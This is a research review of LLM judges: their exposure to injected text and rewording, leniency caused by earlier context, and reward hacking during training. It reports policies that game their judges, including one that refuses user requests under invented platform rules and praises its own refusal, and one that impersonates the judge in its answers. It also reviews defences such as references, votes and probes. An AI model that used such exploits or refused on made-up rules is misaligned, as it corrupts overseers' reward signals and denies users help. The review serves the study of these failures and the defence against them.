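These results provide almost no evidence about whether reasoning helps. The rates correspond to about six reversed verdicts for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, about three with reasoning, and about one for Opus 5.5. If two judges were equally resistant, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time, and a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about an eighth of the time. None of these differences is statistically significant. Qwen3.5-4B had far more room to improve, and thinking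 raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 65.6% to 84.0%, but Subramanian tested it against injections only with thinking off.

The low rates for the larger judges apply to three fixed texts. An attacker who tailored the text to a particular judge might do better.

### Thinking and the detection of attacks

In March 2026, Le and colleagues studied a related task, in which a judge decides whether a message to a chatbot is an attack. Their 929 messages included 770 harmless ones from Singapore's public-service chatbots, some of them blunt commands that resemble attacks. The other 159 were attacks generated by a language model. Every model they compared, all from 2025, had a higher F1 score with thinking off than with it on.

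The experiment measured the value of extra thinking for judges that already reasoned in writing, so it does not show that reasoning is useless against injections. Even with thinking off, the judges had to write a draft classification and criticize it before giving a verdict. The extra thinking was also short, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for some models and a low-effort setting for others. A model that can recognize an attack on a chatbot may still fall for one aimed at itself.

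### The same question in different words

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that attacks through the system prompt, which contains the grading instructions, were considerably more effective than attacks through the graded text. Outsiders can rarely edit this prompt, but developers often revise it, and even an innocent change can alter verdicts.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how rewording the grading prompt affects verdicts, using 880 items and 25 judges. Each item came with two instructions meant to ask the same thing, for example whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". The effect of rewording is the share of verdicts that repeat when the wording stays the same, minus the share that repeat when it changes.

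When Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it repeated 99.8% of its ratings when given the same grading prompt again and 79.2% when given a reworded one, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

Rewording caused average losses of 18.1 points for coherence ratings, 5.7 for yes-or-no questions about facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Several judges came from the same companies and may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that the last two losses exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

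Much of the instability in coherence ratings came from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ratings to switch between. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the drop shrank to 7.4 points. Most changes on the full scale were of a single point.

Stronger judges may be more stable, but the evidence is mixed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges were more stable in a small check on LLMBar. In JudgeSense, Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, lost 33.2 points on coherence when the grading prompt was reworded, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2. But among three Qwen3 models from 2025, the larger ones were not consistently more stable.

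A small gap between same-wording and cross-wording agreement can also be misleading. When Haiku 4.5 ran inside an agent program that sent it items in batches, its agreement with itself on coherence fell to 68.4% with the same wording and 56.0% across wordings. The gap shrank to 12.4 points even though the judge had become less reliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore disregard the gap when a judge repeats fewer than 90% of its verdicts.

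JudgeSense included no OpenAI models and did not compare judges with and without reasoning. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgment, so some of the changed verdicts may be justified.

### Stricter, or worse at judging

JudgeSense counts how many verdicts change but does not show whether the judge has become stricter, more lenient or less able to tell good answers from bad. Suppose a judge checks 100 flawed solutions and 100 sound ones. It correctly flags 90 of the flawed solutions and mistakenly flags 30 of the sound ones. The table shows two ways a new prompt could change these counts.

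| Judge | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 90 | 30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| More lenient | 80 | 17 | 81.5% | 1.80 | 0.06 |
| Less able | 82 | 43 | 69.5% | 1.09 | −0.37 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to report one of them. With H as the share of flawed solutions flagged and F as the share of sound ones flagged,

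d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2,

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A higher d′ means that the judge discriminates better, and a higher c means that it is more reluctant to flag anything.

The lenient judge tells flawed solutions from sound ones as well as before, and its accuracy barely changes. But it now accepts 20 flawed solutions instead of 10, so a policy in training would be rewarded for twice as many. If the judge gives scores, a developer can undo this shift by moving the pass mark, but doing so can't restore the performance of the less able judge.

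### A history of audits and repairs

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, applied this distinction to judges that check mathematics solutions. They measured false alarms, which are errors a judge reports in solutions that human annotators found correct.

Adding an instruction to be lenient lowered Ministral-3-14B's false-alarm rate by 13.9 percentage points, and adding an instruction to be strict raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate by 12.3 points. The leniency instruction had no clear effect on the Qwen model.

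The main experiment, from August 2026, varied the earlier conversation and kept the instructions the same. Before the judge received a solution, its context contained an exchange in which it had audited a different solution and then carried out a repair request. In the comparison condition, the exchange was equally long but about something other than auditing. The text of the current task was identical in every case.

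The history of auditing and repair made the judges more lenient. Compared with the unrelated exchange, it reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 points across all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings. With the main wording, false alarms fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 3.6 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 8.8 for Ministral.

The judges do not seem to have simply copied the tone of the earlier exchange. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite a 2026 study by Temkit that found models' judgments drift towards the tone of the conversation before them, especially when it is negative. If the judges were doing this, an earlier audit that found an error should have made them more critical. For Ministral, such an audit instead lowered false alarms by a further 4 to 6 points with every wording. The other two models showed no consistent difference, and one of them had often failed to make a real repair in the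 earlier exchange.

In all 15 combinations, c was higher than with no history, and the difference was statistically clear in 13. The change in d′ was not statistically clear in any. The judges' strictness therefore changed, but it is less certain whether their ability did, because the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for c, and 13 of the 15 estimates for d′ suggested a slight improvement.

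Leniency helped here because the judges had been too strict. Without any history, Ministral reported errors in 69% of the correct solutions. One of the researchers checked 50 of these error reports by hand and found that 41 were wrong. With the history, the share of real errors the judges missed rose by 0.3 to 1.6 points, but false alarms fell by more. For a judge that already accepts too much, the same shift would be harmful.

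Those experiments ran with thinking off. With thinking on, the two Qwen models became much better judges, and their false alarm rates without a history fell from 18.5% and 23.2% to about 6%. The history still lowered false alarms by 1.3 and 1.1 points from the rate after the unrelated exchange. This is a relative reduction of 18–20%, compared with 14–22% with thinking off, so thinking did not make the judges proportionally less sensitive to the history.

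The effect may not extend to other judges. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested only open-weight models and excluded two Gemma models whose false alarm rates had barely changed in response to instructions about strictness. For one of these, Gemma-4-31B, the history *raised* false alarms by 1.6 points.

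## What happens when a model is trained against a reasoning judge

A rare flaw in a judge matters much more in training than in a fixed test, where researchers choose the manipulations in advance. During training, the policy writes many different answers, and the learning algorithm reinforces whichever ones the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. Suppose a quirk of wording makes a judge accept 1% of a policy's wrong answers. A test with 100 wrong answers has a 37% chance of missing the flaw, and a judge that fails once still looks 99% reliable. But if the policy writes hundreds of wrong answers per training step, the judge will reward at least one of them at nearly every step.

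In the 2026 runs of Lyu and colleagues, exploitation began after a pattern had received only 234 to 804 rewards, while a full run contained 76,800 answers. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one exploitable pattern, and the policy still exploited the judge in all four. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

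### A large judge and its smaller copies

The most direct test of reasoning judges in training comes from a March 2026 study by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. They studied open-ended requests, which have no correct answer to check against, so they used one model's judgments as the standard. That model was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, on its longest thinking setting.

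The standard judge first scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then trained smaller Qwen3 models, also from 2025, to reproduce these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to write only the score. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the standard judge's thinking as well, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (judge's score − standard judge's score)² / 81.

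A judge that gives 7 where the standard judge gave 9 thus earns 1 − 4/81 = 0.95.

Next, each small judge supplied the rewards for training three policies: Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, and Qwen3-4B. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If a judge put 60% on a 9 and 40% on an 8, the reward was 8.6. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, which took about five days. Finally, the standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

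If a small judge is a good substitute for the standard judge, both judges' scores should rise together as the model trains. If the model is reward hacking, the small judge's scores rise while the standard judge's fall.

### Two kinds of judge, two outcomes

Most policies trained on non-reasoning judges reached the top score of 9 from their own judge. By the end of training, the standard judge scored all of them badly. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point, but the same decline followed at all four penalty strengths they tested.

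With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the standard judge's scores kept rising too. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, which looks like a success on a graph.

The Llama policy had stopped doing what users asked. It refused their requests, claimed that a platform rule forbade them, invented a rule to match, and then praised its own refusal in a passage formatted to look as if it came after the answer. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its outputs and found this strategy throughout.

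In one example, the user wanted an essay about habits that lead to success. In its reasoning, the standard judge accepted the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was correct, noted nothing adversarial in the answer and gave it a 9. The judge's prompt already included instructions to look for answers crafted to win a high score and rate them as very poor. The researchers rewrote the prompt to target this strategy, and the judge still missed it. Once the judge had accepted the rule, a high score followed logically, so more careful reasoning from the same premise would not have helped.

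The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and behind only OpenAI's o3 among the 2025 models listed. It scored 39.1% on hard technical prompts. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

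Training against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs produced a policy that cheated even more successfully. Built on a small Llama model from 2024, it scored 90.8% on the leaderboard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, about level with o3, one of the best models of 2025. The policy added requirements to the user's request that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1, which graded the answers, tended to mistake these for the user's own and marked down the other answer for ignoring them.

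### Why agreement did not predict the outcome

The table shows how well several of the 2025 judges agreed with the standard judge before policy training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The last column describes how the standard judge later scored the policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
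| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, 982 tokens of thinking | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, 200 tokens | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8B, reasoning, 43 tokens | 79.9 | Mostly collapsed |

The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the standard judge more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained against it collapsed. As with RRM-32B, the problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy. Giving the 14B judge rubrics, which are lists of criteria that the standard judge wrote for each request, raised its agreement above that of every reasoning judge in the table, but the policies trained against it still collapsed.

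Two conditions mattered, and one was that the judge learned from the standard judge's own reasoning. Writing out reasoning was not enough. Liu and colleagues trained two judges by reinforcement learning alone, so these judges reasoned in writing but had never seen how the standard judge reasoned. The 4B version lost less than one point of agreement, but policies trained against it exploited it in the same way that policies exploited the non-reasoning judges.

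The other was the amount of thinking. Liu and colleagues had the standard judge think briefly, moderately or at length, and trained an 8B judge on each kind of reasoning. The resulting judges used an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies trained against the judge that thought least earned high rewards soonest and showed the worst reward hacking. The moderate judge did better, particularly with the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average its policies did not match those of the judge that thought longest. The briefest judge also had about a quarter fewer training examples than the others, which may explain some of its weakness. The other two had equal numbers of examples, so that difference does not explain the gap between them.

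Reasoning was not enough when the judge was very small or had not been trained on the standard judge's scores. A 1.7B reasoning judge slowed the decline but did not stop it. The original Qwen3-4B, which had no such training, soon gave higher rewards to the policies trained against it, but their scores from the standard judge improved little.

A "High" in the table doesn't mean the answers were good, given how the Llama policy earned its score. Long thinking and imitation made the small judges' scoring closer to that of gpt-oss-120b, so a policy that learns to score well with one of these judges will probably score well with gpt-oss-120b too, whether or not its answers deserve it.

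### What the standard judge leaves unknown

A low score from gpt-oss-120b is fairly good evidence that a policy has gone wrong, but a high score is much weaker evidence of success because the judge also gave top marks to refusals. The only human evaluation came from the researchers, who read some of the outputs.

It is therefore unclear whether the policies became more helpful during the slow rise before the refusals took over. If they did, a developer could benefit from a reasoning judge by stopping early, but could not tell from the standard judge's scores when to stop. It is also unclear whether users would prefer any policy trained with a reasoning judge to the best one trained with a non-reasoning judge. Human ratings of answers saved at different steps would settle both questions. No later study seems to have collected such ratings or repeated the experiment with another standard judge.

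### Training runs with known answers

Researchers can get around the problem by using mathematics, where they can hide the correct answers from the judge and use them only to measure what happens. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a 2025 model that reasoned before each ruling. The judge ruled on each solution eight times, and the share of favourable rulings was the reward.

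The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. At its peak, the policy was more accurate than its judge, which could solve 66.7% of the problems. A weaker judge can evidently improve a policy before the policy learns mainly to exploit it. A policy trained on the correct answers instead reached 77.3%.

The exploit resembled the one Liu and colleagues found. The policy inserted remarks that impersonated the judge into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60%, almost all did. The policy also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed.

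Over the same period, the judge's written replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and its checking became more superficial, although the developer had not changed the judge or its settings. The answers a judge reads affect how much it writes, so a judge that thinks at length at the start of training may think only briefly by the end.

Kenton and colleagues also switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited the judge faster. This fits the finding that less thinking makes a judge easier to exploit, and here comparison with the correct answers confirmed the exploitation. However, the change made the judge worse at mathematics as well as briefer, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of the two led to the faster exploitation.

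The judge stayed accurate for much longer when the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge ruled. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. But the critic exploited the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won nearly every exchange by writing at great length. Even with limits of up to 150 words, it learned to quibble over the wording of problems.

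*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides similar evidence from grade-school mathematics for judges that answer immediately. None of the judges had a reference answer. When a small policy was trained against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge from 2024, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

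Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted were ordinary, fluent solutions. One was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A reader skimming them would notice nothing odd, whereas the invented rules would stand out.

Larger judges resisted manipulation better within each model family, but size did not predict resistance well across families. Wang measured the rise in each judge's false positive rate as a percentage of the largest possible rise. Among 2024 judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this was 37% for Qwen2.5, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo 2.

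Wang also trained the policies on the correct answers, to check that training in this set-up could improve them. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5B policy by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason that policy failed to improve when trained against them. The smallest policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges is weak evidence of a problem with them. Its fall to 9% is still evidence of one.

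### Models that grade steps

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution and mostly write no rationale, did even worse when a policy was trained against them. Tiwari and colleagues used two of them to train a 2024 policy model, the 1.5B Qwen2.5, on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. They summarize the result as rewards above 0.9 on a 0-to-1 scale with accuracy below 4%, though the individual runs differed. With Skywork's 1.5B reward model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8 and accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's 7B reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero.

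To find out what Skywork's model had been rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Before training it had been 0.246, so style accounts for

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. The other 57% survived the rewording, but with accuracy near zero there is no reason to credit it to better mathematics.

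When trained against Qwen's model, the policy ended up writing only a single opening sentence, similar to the empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' failed run. Tiwari and colleagues scored a solution by its worst step, so an empty answer avoided a low score because it had no steps to fault.

Fixed tests had not predicted this outcome. Before the training runs, Tiwari and colleagues used an automated search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised the score given by Skywork's small model from 0.24 to 0.95 but failed completely against Qwen's model, which then did worse in training. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) reports another fixed test, in which padding a solution with restated steps raised the score from Qwen's model by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases. That result would have led a developer to watch for longer answers, but in training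 the policy made its answers as short as it could.

The training runs also have a weakness, because a policy this small can solve hardly any competition problems and Tiwari and colleagues report no run that used the correct answers as the reward. The policy's low accuracy shows that the judge's high scores did not reflect correct solutions, but training against a perfect judge might not have raised that accuracy much either.

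### Training with a stronger judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested at Scale AI whether a better judge solves the problem, using medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the judge marked as met. The two judges were GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' decisions.

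At regular points in training, the researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the judge had just begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving.

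The stronger judge clearly helped, but it is harder to know how much of this is due to reasoning, since both judges had to explain each decision and gpt-oss-120b is a more capable model. Each set-up also had only one training run.

A stronger judge did not make the policy better overall. On medical questions, a panel that was given the criteria preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model 85.8% of the time. Without the criteria, the panel preferred the original model 78.4% of the time. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalized it for being wrong or too long. Even a judge that applied these criteria perfectly would have pushed the policy toward such answers. The panel consists of language models, though,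 so human readers might disagree with it here too.

### From one judge's flaws to shared flaws

These results may mean that better reasoning removes the flaws specific to one judge and leaves the policy to exploit flaws that many judges share. No study has tested this directly. If it is right, reward hacking becomes harder to detect as judges improve, because a second judge used as a check will tend to make the same errors.

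The experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this reading. The Llama policy trained against reasoning judges learned to fool both the standard judge and GPT-4.1, whereas policies trained against non-reasoning judges did not score well with the standard judge. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained also learned to write the judge's assessment into its answers, although its judge was a Gemini model unrelated to gpt-oss-120b.

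Mahmoud and colleagues found that their two judges made the same kinds of mistakes. Both marked a criterion as met when the answer met only part of it, gave credit for things the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other judge, but the share of each type was nearly identical for the two judges.

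Wang's results suggest that the strength of the judge may matter more than whether it reasons. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judges and showed them to a 3B Llama judge, also from 2024. None of these judges reasoned. The answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, while those that had fooled the two stronger ones fooled it to some extent. Some of the answers counted as fooling the strongest judge were actually correct but had been misread by the scoring program, so the effect may be smaller than it looks.

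The main objection is that the successful reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b. An exploit that works on them should therefore work on gpt-oss-120b too, even if no other judge has the same flaw. Policies trained against judges that reasoned without imitating it could not fool the standard judge, which supports this objection. The main remaining evidence that the flaw is widely shared comes from GPT-4.1, which is made by the same company as gpt-oss-120b. The Llama policy probably exploited some flaws that the judges inherited from gpt-oss-120b and some that many judges share. Scoring its refusals with judges from several other companies would show how much each kind contributed.

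## Protecting a judge with references, votes and separate detectors

A stronger judge may still share flaws with the one it replaces, so developers also add safeguards around the judge, though none covers every failure.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge given a correct answer only needs to compare other answers with it, so its own mistakes in solving the problem matter less. In November 2026, Subramanian tested this on the 14 decision models, which write no reasoning. GPT-5.6 reasoned through each question and wrote one short reference answer. The decision models then estimated whether each answer being judged agreed with the reference.

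Without references, the 14 models picked the better answer in 66.6–84.6% of JudgeBench pairs. With references, 11 of them reached 90.3–93.4%, about as accurate as GPT-5.6 (93.1%) and Opus 5.5 (94.7%), which reasoned without a reference. References also removed the effect of length. On RM-Bench, the small decision model Kev-4B was 26.0 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate than when the better answer was more elaborate. With a reference, it was 1.9 points more accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate.

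This set-up still depends on reasoning, but GPT-5.6 saw only the question when it worked out the reference, so no text in an answer could mislead it. The decision model does read the answer and may still be misled by it. Subramanian tested hidden instructions only on judges without references, and gave no references to the language-model judges, so the study doesn't show how much a reasoning judge would gain from having one.

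A reference does not stop a judge from accepting empty answers. Every judge in Zhao and colleagues' 2025 tests had one.

Most of the cost is in writing the reference. Judging 1,000 JudgeBench pairs using Kev-4B with references cost $4.47, while using GPT-5.6 to judge them directly with reasoning cost $6.76. The saving is much larger when many answers share a reference. On questions with 16 candidate answers, the decision model Jev with a reference put a correct answer first 90.8% of the time and cost half a cent per question. GPT-5.6 with reasoning put a correct answer first 91.2% of the time and cost 8.3 cents per question. GRPO training could save money in the same way, because it samples several answers to each prompt and they could share a reference.

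### Wrong references and questions without one

If the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it will reject correct answers. When Lee and colleagues substituted plausible but wrong references, GPT-5, a 2025 model, graded by them at least 98% of the time. The model was following its prompt, but this means nearly every mistake in the references becomes a mistake in the grades.

Weaker judges often overrode the reference, and instructions only partly prevented this. On science questions with random substitutes, a more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the accuracy loss of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reduce the loss. Judges also followed the substitute less when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, perhaps because they had enough information about the famous person to detect the wrong answer.

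A developer without references can have the judge write its own, but these don't protect against the judge's misconceptions. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that writing a reference made judges better at spotting wrong answers when the reference was correct. When it was wrong, their performance fell because they penalized correct answers that disagreed with it.

Open-ended tasks have no single right answer to use as a reference. In one part of RewardBench 2, judges choose which of four answers follows precise instructions, though many different answers could follow them. Kev-4B chose correctly 28% of the time when given a reference, barely better than guessing, and 50% when given a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Checklists and rubrics are the usual substitute for references, but Liu and colleagues found that policies still exploited a judge that had them.

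### Why more votes may not help

Another safeguard is to collect several verdicts and take the majority. If each of five independent verdicts is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

If each vote is right with probability 0.4, the same sum gives the majority a 0.32 probability of being right. Voting therefore makes the verdict worse on questions the judge usually gets wrong.

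A judge that is right 60% of the time overall may be almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on others. Yang and colleagues describe this with a beta-binomial model in their July 2026 study. Each question has its own probability q that a verdict is right, and q varies between questions according to a beta distribution:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1.

Here p is the judge's overall accuracy and ρ is the correlation between errors in different verdicts on the same question. The probability that a majority is right is the sum above, evaluated at each value of q and averaged over the distribution of q.

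When ρ is close to 0, q is nearly the same for every question and the verdicts are nearly independent. As ρ approaches 1, q is almost always close to 0 or 1, so the judge tends to repeat the same verdict on a question and extra votes rarely change the result. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.7, a majority of five votes is right 60.3% of the time, compared with 68.3% for independent votes.

Measured correlations were about this high or higher. When Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same model on LLMBar, ρ was 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models from 2025. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Five independent votes would have lowered its score to about 43%, because a single vote was wrong more often than right.

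On LLMBar, the beta-binomial predictions typically missed the observed accuracy by 0.8 points, while predictions that assumed independent votes missed by 7.8 points. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the same votes, so the close fit shows that the model describes these juries well but does not show that it could predict a new jury's accuracy.

### Panels of different models

Judges from different companies might be expected to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 that came from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

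n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of these items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But a developer needs labelled examples to know which judge is best, so a panel may still be useful without them.

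Choosing judges from different families helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 across families and about 0.44 within a family, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The panel's effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and its accuracy fell to 69.2%.

Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable minority readings, since people disagreed about many of the items. But on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

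### Pooling the flaws that judges find

Several judges can still help if they share what they find instead of only voting. Suppose each of three judges independently spots a faulty step with probability 0.5 and wrongly flags a sound step with probability 0.05. A majority catches the fault half the time, no better than one judge. If one report is enough to flag a step, the three catch the fault 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time, but false alarms rise to 14.3%, so someone must check the reports.

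In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) at Amazon had several AI judges look for flaws in about 200 solutions to advanced mathematics problems, in which humans had marked the faulty steps. Each judge listed the flaws it found, with evidence. Then either another model call checked and merged the lists, or the judges debated them. The score was the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps flagged and the share of sound steps left unflagged.

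Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model, scored 80.3 after merging and 82.3 after debate, while the best single copy scored about 69. Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 73.7 and GPT-5.4 alone 83.9. The debate cost $12.35 for all the solutions, compared with $79.13 for a single pass by Opus 4.6, but took about eleven times as many calls.

Simple majority voting scored 9 to 26 points below debate across six panels, because the judges seldom flagged the same step. Accepting every reported flaw captured most of debate's gain and beat debate on two of the six panels, so the improvement came mainly from collecting more observations. More observations should help when individual judges miss errors, but there is less reason to expect them to help against a cue that influences every judge in the same way. The experiment used fixed solutions and did not test whether a policy in training could exploit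 such a panel.

### Making a cue useless for predicting the reward

Training can also make a judge more resistant, as when Zhao and colleagues trained the Master-RM judges to reject empty answers. Developers can try to stop a judge from relying on a superficial cue by training it on many examples in which the cue accompanies a wrong answer, but the judge can then learn to count the cue against an answer, so its judgments still depend on the cue.

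Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, avoided this by attaching an invented majority opinion to the right answer in half the training questions and to a wrong answer in the other half. The model reasoned in writing before it answered. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, and with only two options as in the tests, it earned the following:

| Option favoured by the claim | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer |
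|---|---|---|
| Wrong option | 1 + a | −a |
| Right option | 1 | −b |

The bonus a encourages the model to resist false claims, and the penalty b discourages it from rejecting true ones. The model gets no bonus for agreeing with a true claim.

The claim can carry some information about the reward. If a model cannot tell which option is right, following every claim earns (1 − a)/2 on average and opposing every claim earns (1 + a − b)/2. These are equal only when b = 2a. In practice, the trained model did not learn to oppose claims by default. On questions where the claim favoured the right option, the accuracy of the 2025 model Qwen3-4B rose from 83.8% to 91.9%. Where the claim favoured the wrong option, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3%, and the robustness rate rose from 63.6% to 80.0%.

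Training only on misleading claims made the model contrarian. Its robustness rate against false claims reached 84.2%, but its rate for true claims fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

The researchers also tested cues left out of training. On the same test questions, the robustness rate against invented authority rose from 68.5% to 72.9%. Against irrelevant information it rose from 40.6% to 79.7%, but this gain is doubtful because the untrained model's published results for irrelevant information are almost identical on two sets of questions, which suggests a copying error. On two other benchmarks, the rate for this cue was already above 90% before training and rose by less than five points. Training did not help with position. When the right option came second, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%.

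Training models to copy unbiased reasoning worked less well than reinforcement learning. In a sample of 50 rationales from these copying models, 89% included statements about thinking independently, but only 12% used any knowledge of the subject. A developer reading such rationales could easily mistake these statements for resistance to bias.

All of these tests used multiple-choice questions with known answers. The researchers leave applying the method to judges for future work, which would need pairs of answers where the better one is known. The method also corrects for only the cues a developer thinks of, or ones similar enough for the training to carry over.

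### Reading bias in the judge's activations

A cue may leave a trace inside the judge even when the rationale does not mention it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such traces in three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The judges scored answers from 1 to 10, with and without cues such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. That kind of note lowered the scores given by Llama 3.1 8B, the 2024 model studied most, by an average of 1.56 points. People rated the answers equally good with and without the cues.

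For pairs where the cue moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction, the researchers subtracted the judge's activations for the plain answer from those for the altered one. They combined these differences into a single direction, v, for each kind of cue. They then changed the activations, h, at one layer:

h′ = h + αv.

Adding v while the judge read a plain answer lowered the score, as the cue had done. Subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer returned the score almost to its original level. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so the result was not due to general disruption. The direction for a different cue had about half the effect of the matching one, which suggests that the cues partly share a mechanism.

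To detect biased scores, the researchers measured how far the activations at each layer pointed along these directions. A simple classifier used these measurements to predict whether the cue would lower the score by at least one point. Its AUROC was 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not seen. A more complex classifier did better on familiar benchmarks (0.93) but worse on unseen ones (0.75).

This detector predicts scores that are too low. Training pushes a policy toward text that makes scores too high, and most of the positive cues hardly raised them. The exception was a claim that the answer had been carefully revised, which raised the average score from 5.84 to 6.61. Until someone tests the method on inflated scores, there is little evidence that it protects against reward hacking.

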